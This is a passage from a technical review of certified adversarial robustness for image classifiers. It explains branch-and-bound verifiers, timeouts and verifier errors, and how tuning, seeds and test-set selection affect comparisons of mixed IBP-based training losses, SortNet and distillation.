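When the verifier adds these, x2 cancels, which leaves h1 + h2 − 2 ≤ x1 ≤ 1. IBP's bound on the same sum is 2. With this tighter range, the upper lines for the second layer are

ReLU(h1 + h2 − 2) ≤ (h1 + h2)/3, ReLU(h1 − h2) ≤ ½(h1 − h2) + 1.

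Putting everything together gives d ≤ ⅔·x1 + ½·x2 − 8/3, which is at most −1.5. Linear bounds therefore prove that the network is robust, while IBP's bound of +1 does not.

The problem gets harder if the last constant in the formula for d is −3 instead of −5, which raises every value of d by 2. The true maximum is then −1, so the network is still robust, but the linear bound is +0.5, which is too high to prove robustness.

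### Splitting a ReLU

Branch-and-bound handles such cases by dividing the problem. For each wrong class, it works as follows:

1. Compute an upper bound on the logit difference, starting with the whole box.
2. If the bound is negative, this part of the problem is finished.
3. If not, run the network on promising inputs, such as the one where the linear bound is highest. If the logit difference is positive at one of them, that input is a counterexample and the search ends.
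4. If there is no counterexample, choose an unstable ReLU and create two subproblems. In one the ReLU is on, so its output equals its input. In the other it is off, so its output is zero.
5. Return to step 1 for each subproblem. Stop when no subproblem is left, which completes the proof, or when the time runs out.

The ReLU is linear in each of the two cases, so the verifier no longer has to approximate it. In the modified example, the bound of +0.5 is highest at (1, 1), where the network's actual output is −1, so this is not a counterexample. Splitting h2 and then h1 gives:

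| Subproblem | Bound on d | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole box | +0.5 | Undecided |
| h2 off | −1 | Proved |
| h2 on | +0.33 | Undecided |
| h2 on, h1 off | −3 | Proved |
| h2 on, h1 on | −1 | Proved |

When h2 is off, h1 + h2 − 2 equals h1 − 2, which is never positive, so d is at most 2 − 3 = −1. When both units are on, h1 + h2 − 2 equals 2·x1 − 2, which is also never positive. The network's four unstable ReLUs have up to 16 combinations of states, but three cases are enough for a proof.

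Splitting does not help IBP in this example. Even when h1 and h2 are both on, IBP treats them as two separate ranges from 0 to 2, so its bound stays at +3.

Under IBP's loose bounds, a SABR-trained CNN7 has thousands of unstable ReLUs for a typical image. No computer could check every combination, so the verifier must choose splits that tighten the bound quickly. De Palma and colleagues use a method that takes into account the area between a ReLU's upper and lower lines, which IBP-R's penalty reduces during training.

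### Three verifiers

Most of the certified accuracies for mixed losses come from three verifiers, which differ mainly in how they compute their bounds.

Müller and colleagues used MN-BaB to verify networks trained with SABR, and Mao and colleagues used it for TAPS. MN-BaB encloses the network's outputs in polyhedra instead of boxes. Its constraints can cover several ReLUs at once, so it accounts for interactions between them that a separate pair of lines for each ReLU would miss.

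De Palma and colleagues built their verifier on OVAL, an open-source branch-and-bound framework. It first runs IBP and CROWN, which settle many images quickly. For the rest, it tightens the bounds on the unstable units by adjusting the slopes of their lower lines, and then starts splitting. It also runs a 500-step attack repeatedly with different settings to look for counterexamples.

Kaulen and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, whose bounding method is also part of the OVAL setup. The α refers to the adjustable slopes, not to the over-approximation coefficient. The choice of slope can greatly affect the bound. In the example, a slope of 0 for h2's lower line gives an upper bound of 2 on h1 − h2, while a slope of 1 gives 3. The β refers to multipliers that add the conditions from earlier splits, such as x1 − x2 ≥ 0, to the bound calculation. With this method, graphics cards can process many subproblems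 at once, and Kaulen and colleagues ran up to 1,024 together on CIFAR-10.

For speed, these verifiers usually compute the bounds on hidden units once, before the first split, and then tighten only the output bound. This can require extra splits. In the example, keeping the original bounds on the second layer's inputs would give +0.33 in both cases after the split on h2, so the case with h2 off would need further splitting.

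*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) updates these hidden bounds with less computation by removing inputs that earlier bounds have already ruled out. In the modified example, the first linear bound is ⅔·x1 + ½·x2 − ⅔. Wherever this is negative, the network is already proved correct, so any counterexample must have x1 ≥ 0.25 and x2 ≥ 0. In that smaller box, x1 + x2 is at least 0.25, so the first ReLU is always on and the verifier does not need to split it.

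The method then evaluates its stored linear formulas on the smaller box instead of deriving new ones. On one network with 800 to 1,600 unstable units, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, while a full recalculation took 10 seconds. A slower variant applies the conditions from the splits directly to each hidden bound. On some benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues needed up to 96% fewer subproblems. The method is now part of α,β-CROWN, which won the annual verification competition VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026.

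Faster verifiers can raise the certified accuracy of existing networks, but only up to their adversarial accuracy. In De Palma's reruns of CC-IBP at 2/255, adversarial accuracy was 5.5 points higher than certified accuracy.

### How much the verifier matters

De Palma and colleagues certified the same CC-IBP networks in three ways. For the middle column, they used the better of the IBP and CROWN bounds for each image.

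| Benchmark | IBP | IBP or CROWN | Branch-and-bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 94.30% | 96.37% | 98.43% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 92.22% | 92.22% | 93.46% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.00% | 52.37% | 63.78% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.02% | 34.02% | 35.27% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.05% | 23.58% | 26.39% |
| ImageNet (64 × 64), 1/255 | 0.92% | 10.64% | 11.87% |

Branch-and-bound helps most on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where it certifies over 11 points more than CROWN, compared with just over one point more at 8/255. Training at the larger radius uses α = 0.5, which keeps the IBP bounds fairly tight and leaves less for a stronger verifier to prove.

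The networks in the table differ in dataset and radius as well as in α. Müller and colleagues' SABR networks isolate the effect of the training loss because they differ only in λ, which sets the size of the training boxes and ranges from 1 down to 0.0125. As λ fell, the accuracy that IBP could certify collapsed, while the accuracy that MN-BaB could certify rose at first.

Müller and colleagues also checked these networks with DeepPoly, which uses linear bounds without branching. Its certified accuracy fell more slowly than IBP's, but DeepPoly, unlike MN-BaB, did not benefit from the more accurate networks. They found the same pattern at 2/255 and 8/255, and a stronger one in a narrower network.

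If a researcher tuned λ using only IBP for verification, certified accuracy would be highest near λ = 1, and SABR would appear to have little advantage over IBP training.

### When proofs become too slow

Verification time also rises as the training loss moves away from IBP. The table adds verification times to Mao and colleagues' results for TAPS on handwritten digits at ε = 0.3. Here w is the relative weight on the TAPS gradient, and the last column is adversarial accuracy minus certified accuracy.

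| Training | Average time per image | Adversarial accuracy | Certified accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP loss alone | 2.3 s | 93.37% | 93.15% | 0.22 |
| w = 1 | 4.5 s | 93.80% | 93.36% | 0.44 |
| w = 5 | 6.9 s | 94.01% | 93.62% | 0.39 |
| w = 10 | 15.7 s | 94.43% | 93.02% | 1.41 |
| w = 15 | 42.8 s | 95.00% | 91.55% | 3.45 |
| w = 20 | 73.7 s | 94.33% | 82.67% | 11.66 |
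| TAPS gradient only | 569.7 s | 94.00% | 45.00% | 49.00 |
| TAPS loss alone | 817.1 s | 94.50% | 17.50% | 77.00 |

Verification of the last four networks reached a two-day limit, so those rows cover only part of the test set. At 817 seconds per image, two days is enough for about 210 images, and all 10,000 would take about three months.

Average verification time is a better warning sign than adversarial accuracy that a network is becoming impossible to certify. Adversarial accuracy hardly changes across the table. From w = 5 to w = 10, the average time more than doubled, while certified accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. A researcher who verifies a few hundred images and sees the average time climbing can increase the weight on the bounds before certified accuracy falls sharply.

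### What a timeout means

Verifiers need a time limit because checking a few difficult images could otherwise take days. De Palma and colleagues allowed 1,800 seconds per image in their main experiments, and Kaulen and colleagues allowed 1,000. An image that reaches the limit counts as uncertified, so timeouts can make the reported certified accuracy too low, but never too high.

Comparisons between papers are harder to interpret, because a faster machine can do more work within the same time limit. De Palma and colleagues used a mixture of consumer and older research graphics cards, while Kaulen and colleagues used much faster H100s. The verifier's settings also matter. Kaulen and colleagues kept α,β-CROWN's standard settings to avoid favouring any training method, although they note that careful tuning is crucial for strong results. On most benchmarks, De Palma and colleagues set their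 verifier to stop early on images that seemed likely to time out, which saves time but may lose a few proofs.

Timeouts also account for most of the verification time. If 1% of the CIFAR-10 test images reach a limit of 1,000 seconds, those 100 images alone take 28 hours. Müller and colleagues took about 28 hours to verify a SABR network on all of CIFAR-10, four times as long as training it took. On TinyImageNet, verification took about two hours and training took two and a half days.

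Kaulen and colleagues recorded the average verification time per image for the best CNN7 networks from each training method:

| Benchmark | MTL-IBP | SABR | CROWN-IBP | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 47.4 s | 52.0 s | 27.1 s | 7.4 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 11.7 s | 15.5 s | 9.1 s | 13.7 s |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 37.4 s | 45.7 s | 15.1 s | 16.3 s |

At 2/255, networks trained with the mixed losses took six to seven times as long to verify as IBP networks. At 8/255, MTL-IBP networks were slightly faster to verify than IBP networks. One reason may be that these IBP networks were also trained on the loss on the unchanged image. The search had given that loss a large weight, which makes the bounds looser.

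At 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues spent 237 hours training and screening 300 MTL-IBP networks, then 1,315 hours verifying the ten with the best combinations of natural and certified accuracy.

### Long or short timeouts

Most of that verification time made little difference to the comparison between networks. When Kaulen and colleagues reduced the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10, they found largely the same set of best networks. At 2/255, the total time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. These reductions are about sixfold and sevenfold, less than the more than tenfold saving they describe. On TinyImageNet they needed a limit of 250 seconds, which roughly halved the time.

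About 85% of the original time at 2/255 therefore went on images that were still undecided after 100 seconds. Since each image can use at most 900 seconds after that, at least 4% of the test images must have been undecided at 100 seconds for the average MTL-IBP network. Some of them were certified later, so the longer limit raised certified accuracy, by similar amounts for the different networks.

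Kaulen and colleagues conclude that researchers should aim for networks that can be verified quickly, rather than use ever longer timeouts to certify a few more images. One of their reasons is that only groups with large computing clusters can follow the current practice. Fast verification also matters in practice, because certified accuracy is measured on a test set, so a user who wants a guarantee for a new image has to run the verifier on that image. An average of 47 seconds on an H100 is too slow for many uses.

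The argument for long timeouts is that, with a short one, certified accuracy depends on the verifier's speed as well as the network's robustness. Short timeouts penalise networks that are robust but slow to verify, and these tend to have higher natural accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues themselves say in an appendix that final published results need long timeouts to reach the highest certified accuracy.

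Their experiment supports giving branch-and-bound a shorter time limit, but it doesn't support replacing it with a much weaker verifier. For the best MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, the rank correlation between the accuracy certified by CROWN and by branch-and-bound was only 0.33, so CROWN was a poor guide to which network was best. At 8/255 the correlation was 0.98. The correlations come from only ten and twelve networks, and the networks at 2/255 had similar certified accuracies, which makes their order harder to predict.

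Limiting verification to methods that need very little compute would also remove much of the benefit of mixed losses at 2/255. With IBP and CROWN alone, De Palma and colleagues' CC-IBP network has 52.37% certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues' IBP baseline has 53.54% with IBP as the verifier, although its natural accuracy is 13 points lower. A larger α would probably raise CC-IBP's certified accuracy under a weak verifier but lower its natural accuracy somewhat.

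Certifying without branch-and-bound is more promising on larger datasets. On TinyImageNet, CC-IBP's certified accuracy of 23.58% without branch-and-bound was higher than the 22.16% that STAPS had reached with it. On 64 × 64 ImageNet, CC-IBP's 10.64% was also higher than SortNet's previous record of 9.54%. A sensible compromise is to use short timeouts when choosing among networks and a long one for the final result, and to report the certified accuracy at both.

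### Errors in the verifier

A faulty verifier can produce a false certificate, but an unsound training loss cannot. Verifiers are complicated programs, and VNN-COMP penalizes their errors heavily. It awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

The organisers of VNN-COMP usually do not know the right answer in advance. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that when two tools disagree, the one that claims a counterexample has to supply it. If the counterexample is valid, the other tool's proof was wrong. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof goes undetected and earns full points.

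Rounding makes even this check difficult. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result. Branch-and-bound stops working on a subproblem as soon as its bound is negative, so some proofs depend on bounds so close to zero that a rounding error could change their sign. PyRAT, which came third in both 2025 and 2026, is designed to keep its bounds valid despite rounding.

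Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so one tool could prove a network robust within 2/255 while another submitted a change slightly larger than 2/255, and both answers could count as correct. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the organisers now require the input to respect the limits exactly. They also run every counterexample through the same version of the same software. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the result to mark another tool's proof as wrong, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

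One of the 2026 entrants, ACT, includes a test for faulty bounds. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the value of every unit lies within the bounds the verifier computed. A value outside its bounds reveals an error even if the verifier's final answer is right. Passing the test does not prove that the verifier is correct, because the samples may miss the inputs where a bound fails.

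Researchers can similarly check published results by attacking the certified images. A successful attack within the permitted radius would disprove a certificate, unless the margin is small enough for rounding to explain it. A second verifier with separately written code is a stronger test, but α,β-CROWN and the OVAL setup of De Palma and colleagues share a bounding method and some software, so an error in what they share could affect both.

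## How large is the gain when every method is tuned equally?

Training and verifying one network can take days, so researchers usually copied earlier results from the original papers instead of rerunning the methods. Two groups have since retrained the main methods under equal conditions. They found that mixed losses keep a clear lead over IBP at small perturbation radii but lose most of their lead at large radii.

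### Why the published figures were hard to compare

Comparisons that copy figures from earlier papers disadvantage IBP the most. The standard IBP figure on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is 52.85%, from a network that Shi and colleagues certified with IBP's own bounds, whereas networks trained with mixed losses were certified with branch-and-bound verifiers. Mao and colleagues later trained an IBP network that reached 54.22% with IBP's bounds and 55.99% with the branch-and-bound verifier MN-BaB. The change of verifier therefore accounted for more than half of the 3.1-point improvement over the standard figure.

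The choice between strong verifiers matters much less. When Mao and colleagues ran MN-BaB and OVAL on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the two disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 images.

Network size and training length also varied. The COLT and IBP-R networks had about an eighth as many parameters as the network used for the IBP figures. At 8/255, De Palma and colleagues trained CC-IBP and MTL-IBP for 260 epochs, whereas TAPS was trained for 160.

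Luck also affected the reported results. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier papers trained each network with three random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the images, and reported only the best result. If certified accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the best of three runs is on average about 0.3 points above the mean. Some of the claimed differences between methods are smaller than this 0.3-point gain.

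Finally, researchers tuned for different goals. De Palma and colleagues tuned for the sum of natural and certified accuracy, while Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy alone. Kaulen and colleagues note that most papers do not disclose what they tuned for. One method can therefore seem more robust than another only because its researchers accepted a lower natural accuracy.

### One codebase for every method

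For their benchmark, CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues implemented all the main methods in one codebase. They trained CNN7 networks on nearly identical schedules and certified them using MN-BaB, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

Earlier code had two faults in how it chose the mean and variance for batch normalisation. Some programs split a batch into parts to save memory, then normalised each part with its own, noisier statistics. Others used running averages for the attack and the robust loss, but the current batch's statistics for the ordinary loss. The two losses were then computed on slightly different networks, so training on their sum did not work properly.

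CTBENCH computes the statistics once per batch and uses them throughout. This let Mao and colleagues add the loss on unchanged images with a weight of up to 0.3, which considerably improved natural and certified accuracy at small radii. They also tuned the ℓ1 penalty and some settings specific to each method. The table gives natural accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
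|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| STAPS | 77.05% / 64.21% | 51.49% / 35.11% | 30.63% / 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |

Nearly every method did better than its published certified accuracy, but IBP improved the most of any method at 2/255. MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in certified accuracy shrank from 10.4 to 8.4 points at 2/255 and from 0.47 to 0.13 points at 8/255. The lead hardly changed on TinyImageNet.

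The mixed losses achieved part of their improvement by giving up natural accuracy. At 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP each had natural accuracy more than a point below their published results, and STAPS was 2.7 points below.

Tuning seems to have mattered more than the corrected code. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, IBP's published certified accuracy was 93.10%. The same settings gave 93.18% in the new code, and tuning raised this to 93.80%. Mao and colleagues warn that this comparison does not cleanly separate the two effects, because the corrected code makes new settings possible.

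Even systematic tuning can miss the best settings if the search is too narrow. For SABR on TinyImageNet, Mao and colleagues kept the subselection ratio λ at 0.4, as in earlier work. De Palma's reruns with λ at 0.004 raised natural accuracy by more than ten points and certified accuracy by more than five. The wide gap between SABR and MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet in the table is therefore mostly due to tuning. The STAPS results, which used a ratio of 0.6, may be too low for the same reason.

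### Comparing whole trade-offs

A network's natural and certified accuracies reflect a choice about how much natural accuracy to give up for robustness. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared each method's full range of trade-offs. One network dominates another if it is at least as good in both natural and certified accuracy and better in at least one. The networks that no other network dominates form the Pareto front.

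For example, one of their SABR networks reached 81.96% natural and 64.11% certified accuracy at 2/255. It dominates the original SABR network, which had 79.24% and 62.84%. Another of their networks, with 79.90% and 64.49%, has lower natural accuracy but slightly higher certified accuracy, so both are on the front.

An automatic search found these networks. It ran three times for each method and benchmark, with 100 trials per run. Each run starts with ten random combinations of settings, then fits a statistical model that predicts both accuracies for untried combinations and chooses the one most likely to improve the front. The search varies 12 settings for IBP and 14 for SABR and MTL-IBP, including the learning rate, the length of the warmup and the training radius.

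After the search, Kaulen and colleagues verified a selection of the best networks with α,β-CROWN, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows the networks at the two ends of each front and one from the middle, again listing natural accuracy first.

| Benchmark | Training | Highest natural | In between | Highest certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 75.26% / 54.29% | 71.40% / 55.54% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
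| | CROWN-IBP | 79.49% / 54.13% | 77.69% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| | SABR | 83.10% / 60.03% | 81.96% / 64.11% | 79.90% / 64.49% |
| | MTL-IBP | 81.54% / 62.82% | 79.87% / 64.54% | 79.10% / 64.61% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 34.24% / 20.79% | 32.12% / 21.60% | 31.92% / 21.82% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 32.38% / 20.71% | 31.21% / 20.96% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| | SABR | 42.27% / 23.13% | 42.10% / 27.42% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
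| | MTL-IBP | 39.80% / 30.45% | – | 39.75% / 30.67% |

The mixed losses have a large lead over IBP on both benchmarks. At 2/255, the MTL-IBP network with the highest certified accuracy beats its IBP counterpart by almost nine points in certified accuracy and ten in natural accuracy. CROWN-IBP is much closer at this radius, within four points of MTL-IBP in certified accuracy and three in natural accuracy. CTBENCH had reported only 67.60% natural and 57.11% certified accuracy for CROWN-IBP, so poor tuning had kept this older method well below the accuracy it could reach.

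However, the tuned versions of IBP and CROWN-IBP are also mixtures. Both can include the ordinary loss on the unchanged image, which Gowal and colleagues used in their original work but later researchers had mostly dropped. In the CROWN-IBP network with 60.94% certified accuracy, this term still has more than 60% of the weight at the end of training. The table therefore compares mixing bounds with an attack to mixing them with the ordinary loss. Mixing with an attack works better at both radii.

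### Which mixed loss is best?

Kaulen and colleagues conclude that SABR is the better choice for high natural accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the evidence for MTL-IBP's advantage is weak, since its highest certified accuracy is only 0.12 points above SABR's. The contrast is much clearer on TinyImageNet, where MTL-IBP's highest certified accuracy is 1.8 points above SABR's, but its highest natural accuracy is 2.5 points lower.

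Some of that contrast may come from the limits of the search. Like two of the SABR networks, the MTL-IBP networks on TinyImageNet use the smallest coefficient the search allowed, 0.001. With a smaller α, MTL-IBP might reach natural accuracies that only SABR reached in this search.

Each method got the same number of trials, but some searches may have been closer to finished than others. Kaulen and colleagues measured progress by the area below and to the left of the front. On TinyImageNet, this area grew by 9% for SABR during the second half of the trials but by only 1% for MTL-IBP, so SABR might have gained more from a longer search.

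They also compared MTL-IBP with CC-IBP and Exp-IBP on CIFAR-10, using only incomplete verifiers. At 2/255, MTL-IBP and CC-IBP performed about equally well, with MTL-IBP better at high certified accuracies and CC-IBP better at high natural accuracies. Exp-IBP was slightly worse than both. At 8/255 the three were close, but MTL-IBP's Pareto front dominated the other two.

The ranking at 2/255 is weak evidence because incomplete verifiers assess the best networks poorly at that radius and are biased towards losses that keep tightening the bounds, such as MTL-IBP. Their results closely match those of branch-and-bound at 8/255, so the result there is more reliable.

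A researcher who already has good settings can get most of the available trade-offs by varying α alone, without a full search. Kaulen and colleagues also took the MTL-IBP settings of De Palma and colleagues and varied only α, over 20 values. With CROWN as the verifier, the resulting front was competitive with that of the full search at 8/255 and somewhat worse at 2/255.

### Tuning on the test set

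For most published results in this field, including CTBENCH and the main results of Kaulen and colleagues, researchers chose the settings based on accuracy on the test images. This makes the results too optimistic, because the network that scores best out of several hundred probably happens to suit those images. Kaulen and colleagues call the practice "clearly problematic" and say they followed it to make their results comparable with earlier work.

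Kaulen and colleagues measured the effect of tuning on the test set by repeating the search on CIFAR-10 with a validation set, a random 20% of the training images, and using the test images only for the final evaluation. At 2/255, the networks tuned on the test set strictly dominated those tuned on the validation set for every method, and at 8/255 they almost always did. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these methods work on new images.

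That conclusion may be too strong. If the networks in the repeated search trained on only the remaining 80% of the images, they would have done worse even without any bias from the test set. De Palma and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of the best coefficient by retraining on the whole training set after choosing α. Their CC-IBP network at 2/255 came within 0.15 points of both accuracies they had published. But they selected only α this way, from five values, and a search over 14 settings has many more chances to fit the test images.

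Tuning on the test set probably distorts the methods' accuracies more than the comparisons between them, because every method gets a similar advantage, though methods with more settings may benefit more.

### Variation between training runs

Two networks trained with identical settings but different random seeds also differ in accuracy. Mao and colleagues trained each network in their benchmark with three seeds. The table gives the mean certified accuracy and the standard deviation.

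| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 55.32 ± 0.68% | 34.99 ± 0.28% | 19.87 ± 0.19% |
| SABR | 63.62 ± 0.22% | 34.97 ± 0.62% | 21.14 ± 0.20% |
| STAPS | 63.96 ± 0.27% | 35.32 ± 0.25% | 22.03 ± 0.25% |
| MTL-IBP | 64.00 ± 0.37% | 35.23 ± 0.18% | 27.49 ± 0.21% |

At 2/255, the gap of more than eight points between IBP and the mixed losses is far larger than the variation between runs, but the gaps among the mixed losses are not. MTL-IBP's lead over STAPS shrinks from 0.20 points in the main results to 0.04 points on average. At 8/255, all four methods are within 0.35 points of each other, and SABR's standard deviation is larger than that. The differences in natural accuracy at 8/255 are more reliable. MTL-IBP averages 53.72% and IBP averages 48.74%.

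Repeating a run with new seeds does not reveal poor tuning. MTL-IBP's lead of over six points on TinyImageNet was about 30 times the standard deviation across seeds, but SABR caught up once De Palma chose a smaller box for it.

Kaulen and colleagues found a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points over three seeds and treat smaller differences from earlier results as insignificant. When they retrained the networks on their fronts at 2/255, some dominated others on average, so a few had reached a front by luck.

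Le and Cao (2026) report much larger variation across seeds in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. They trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, stopping each at 99.4% accuracy, and ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images. At ε = 0.007, the networks were certifiably robust on an average of 54.3% of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For networks that classified photographs of the surface of Mars by whether they showed frost, the standard deviation was as high as 11.8 points.

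Le and Cao compared these figures with the largest improvements in 11 papers on certified robustness, including 7.26 points for SABR. None of the papers gave confidence intervals, and all the improvements were smaller than 11.8 points. Le and Cao conclude that such improvements are likely to be unconvincing.

But they used ordinary cross-entropy training, which does nothing to make a network certifiable, and chose radii at which certified accuracy was falling steeply. On the digits, the average dropped from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at ε = 0.008, or about 30 points for every 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a shift of only about 0.001 in the radius at which certification starts to fail. Networks from certified training are tested on the same kind of digits at ε = 0.1 and 0.3, where Mao and colleagues found standard deviations of at most 0.21 points.

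The extreme variation is therefore no reason to doubt the gain of mixed losses over IBP at 2/255. Le and Cao's recommendation to report confidence intervals still applies when comparing mixed losses with each other, because their results often differ by only a few tenths of a point.

### Large perturbation radii

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Kaulen and colleagues found that tuning removed most of the remaining advantage of mixed losses:

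| Training | Highest natural | In between | Highest certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 62.20% / 28.33% | 56.87% / 32.83% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 61.43% / 28.72% | 55.11% / 33.77% | 49.73% / 34.78% |
| SABR | 59.12% / 28.68% | 58.12% / 31.55% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 58.82% / 32.55% | 55.03% / 34.72% | 51.87% / 35.74% |

All four methods have networks on the combined front. Those with the highest natural accuracy were trained with IBP and CROWN-IBP, while the mixed losses do better where certified accuracy is high. One IBP network on the front has 52.59% natural and 35.09% certified accuracy. The closest MTL-IBP network has 54.18% and 35.27%, so the attack adds only 1.6 points of natural accuracy and 0.2 points of certified accuracy.

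In CTBENCH, MTL-IBP's natural accuracy was almost six points higher than IBP's. The difference is probably due to the loss on the unchanged image. Mao and colleagues capped its weight at 0.3 and chose zero for IBP at this radius. The three IBP networks in the table were trained with about half the weight or more on this loss.

IBP even had the highest certified accuracy on handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, at 94.00%, compared with 93.73% for MTL-IBP and 93.55% for SABR. The differences are small, and Kaulen and colleagues suspect that IBP-based training has reached its limit on this benchmark.

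Mixing helps less at large radii partly because the loss has to stay closer to IBP. With α at about 0.5, the IBP bounds still shape most of the training.

Another possible reason is that adversarial training itself provides less benefit. The next table uses CTBENCH results to compare the certified accuracy of IBP with the adversarial accuracy of a PGD-trained network. The last column shows how much the best mixed loss improved on IBP's certified accuracy.

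| Benchmark | IBP, certified | PGD, adversarial | Gap (points) | Gain from mixing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 98.26% | 98.97% | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Digits, 0.3 | 93.80% | 93.83% | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.99% | 72.41% | 16.42 | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.28% | 35.93% | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 19.82% | 33.16% | 13.34 | 7.91 |

Mixing helps a lot only where PGD training produces a much more robust network than IBP training does. At 8/255, the PGD-trained network resists attacks on only slightly more images than IBP can certify, so adding PGD to the loss can add little robustness. Five benchmarks are too few to establish this as the cause, and CNN7 can do better than the PGD result at 8/255, since EDAC, the stronger form of adversarial training, reached 42.48% adversarial accuracy with it. De Palma's CC-Dist is one attempt to transfer such robustness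 to a certified network, using an adversarially trained network as a teacher.

### A different architecture

The best results at 8/255 come from networks that do not need IBP training. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced SortNet, whose architecture guarantees that if no pixel value changes by more than ε, no logit does either. The prediction is therefore certifiably robust whenever the highest logit exceeds the second highest by more than 2ε (0.063 at 8/255), which can be checked by running the network once.

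Each unit in SortNet adds an offset to every input, takes the absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest, and returns a weighted sum. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. If no input changes by more than ε, no entry in the sorted list does, so the output changes by at most ε.

The sorting is essential. An ordinary network can meet the same guarantee if the absolute weights of each unit add up to at most 1, but Zhang and colleagues prove that such a network cannot closely approximate even a function as simple as the largest of d numbers between 0 and 1. Its error on some input is at least ½ − 1/(2d), or 0.45 for ten numbers, while a network that always answers ½ has an error of at most 0.5.

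Sorting thousands of values for every unit would make training slow. Zhang and colleagues avoid sorting by fixing the weights at 1 − ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on, for some ρ between 0 and 1. Training can then drop each value at random with probability ρ and take the largest that remains. On average, this equals the weighted sum. An epoch on CIFAR-10 takes about 14 seconds.

At 8/255, SortNet reached 54.84% natural and 40.39% certified accuracy. It certified 4.7 points more than the best MTL-IBP network of Kaulen and colleagues, a lead far larger than the variation between training runs. A better verifier could not close this gap, because attacks succeed against the MTL-IBP network in CTBENCH on all but 36.02% of the images. At 2/255, however, SortNet certified 56.94%, about eight points less than the best mixed losses. On TinyImageNet, it certified 18.18%, less than well-tuned IBP.

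More training images raised SortNet's result at 8/255 further. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) used up to ten million artificial images from a diffusion model, an image generator trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. In each epoch, 70% of the images were artificial. The best network reached 54.75% natural accuracy and 41.78% certified accuracy, and the latter may still be the highest at this radius.

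The artificial images acted partly as regularisation. When Altstidl and colleagues trained SortNet without them, removing dropout, which switches off random units during training, lowered certified accuracy from 39.72% to 37.44%. The best network trained with the images did not use dropout. Altstidl and colleagues tested only architectures that limit how much the outputs can change when the input changes, so their experiments don't show whether extra images would help mixed losses as much.

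## Can an adversarially trained teacher improve a certified network?

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, an adversarially trained CNN7 has about 88% natural accuracy, while most of the best networks trained with mixed losses have around 80%. Verifiers can certify almost none of the adversarially trained network's predictions, but another network can still learn from it through knowledge distillation, which trains a student network to imitate an already trained teacher network. The student may imitate the teacher's outputs or features (the values in a hidden layer).

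De Palma's method, CC-Dist, distils features from a CNN7 teacher trained on the adversarial loss alone. The student is another CNN7, trained with CC-IBP plus a term that pulls its features towards the teacher's. The features are the 512 inputs to the last linear layer, or 1,024 on ImageNet. The verifier checks only the student, so the certificates do not depend on the teacher.

### Matching features throughout the box

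Let t_i be the teacher's i-th feature on the unchanged image, and f_i(x′) the student's i-th feature on a changed image x′. The worst-case feature distance is

maximum over all x′ in the box of Σ (f_i(x′) − t_i)².

If this distance is small, the student's features stay close to the teacher's under any attack. The distance is as hard to compute as the worst-case loss, so CC-Dist also uses a lower and an upper bound on it.

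The lower bound is the distance at the attack point that CC-IBP already uses. PGD chose that point for its high cross-entropy, not for its distance from the teacher, so the true maximum may be much larger. For the upper bound, IBP encloses each feature between l_i and u_i. The value furthest from t_i is always at one end of the interval, which gives

Σ max((l_i − t_i)², (u_i − t_i)²).

To mix the two, CC-Dist shrinks each interval towards the feature's value at the attack point, a_i, until a fraction α of its width is left:

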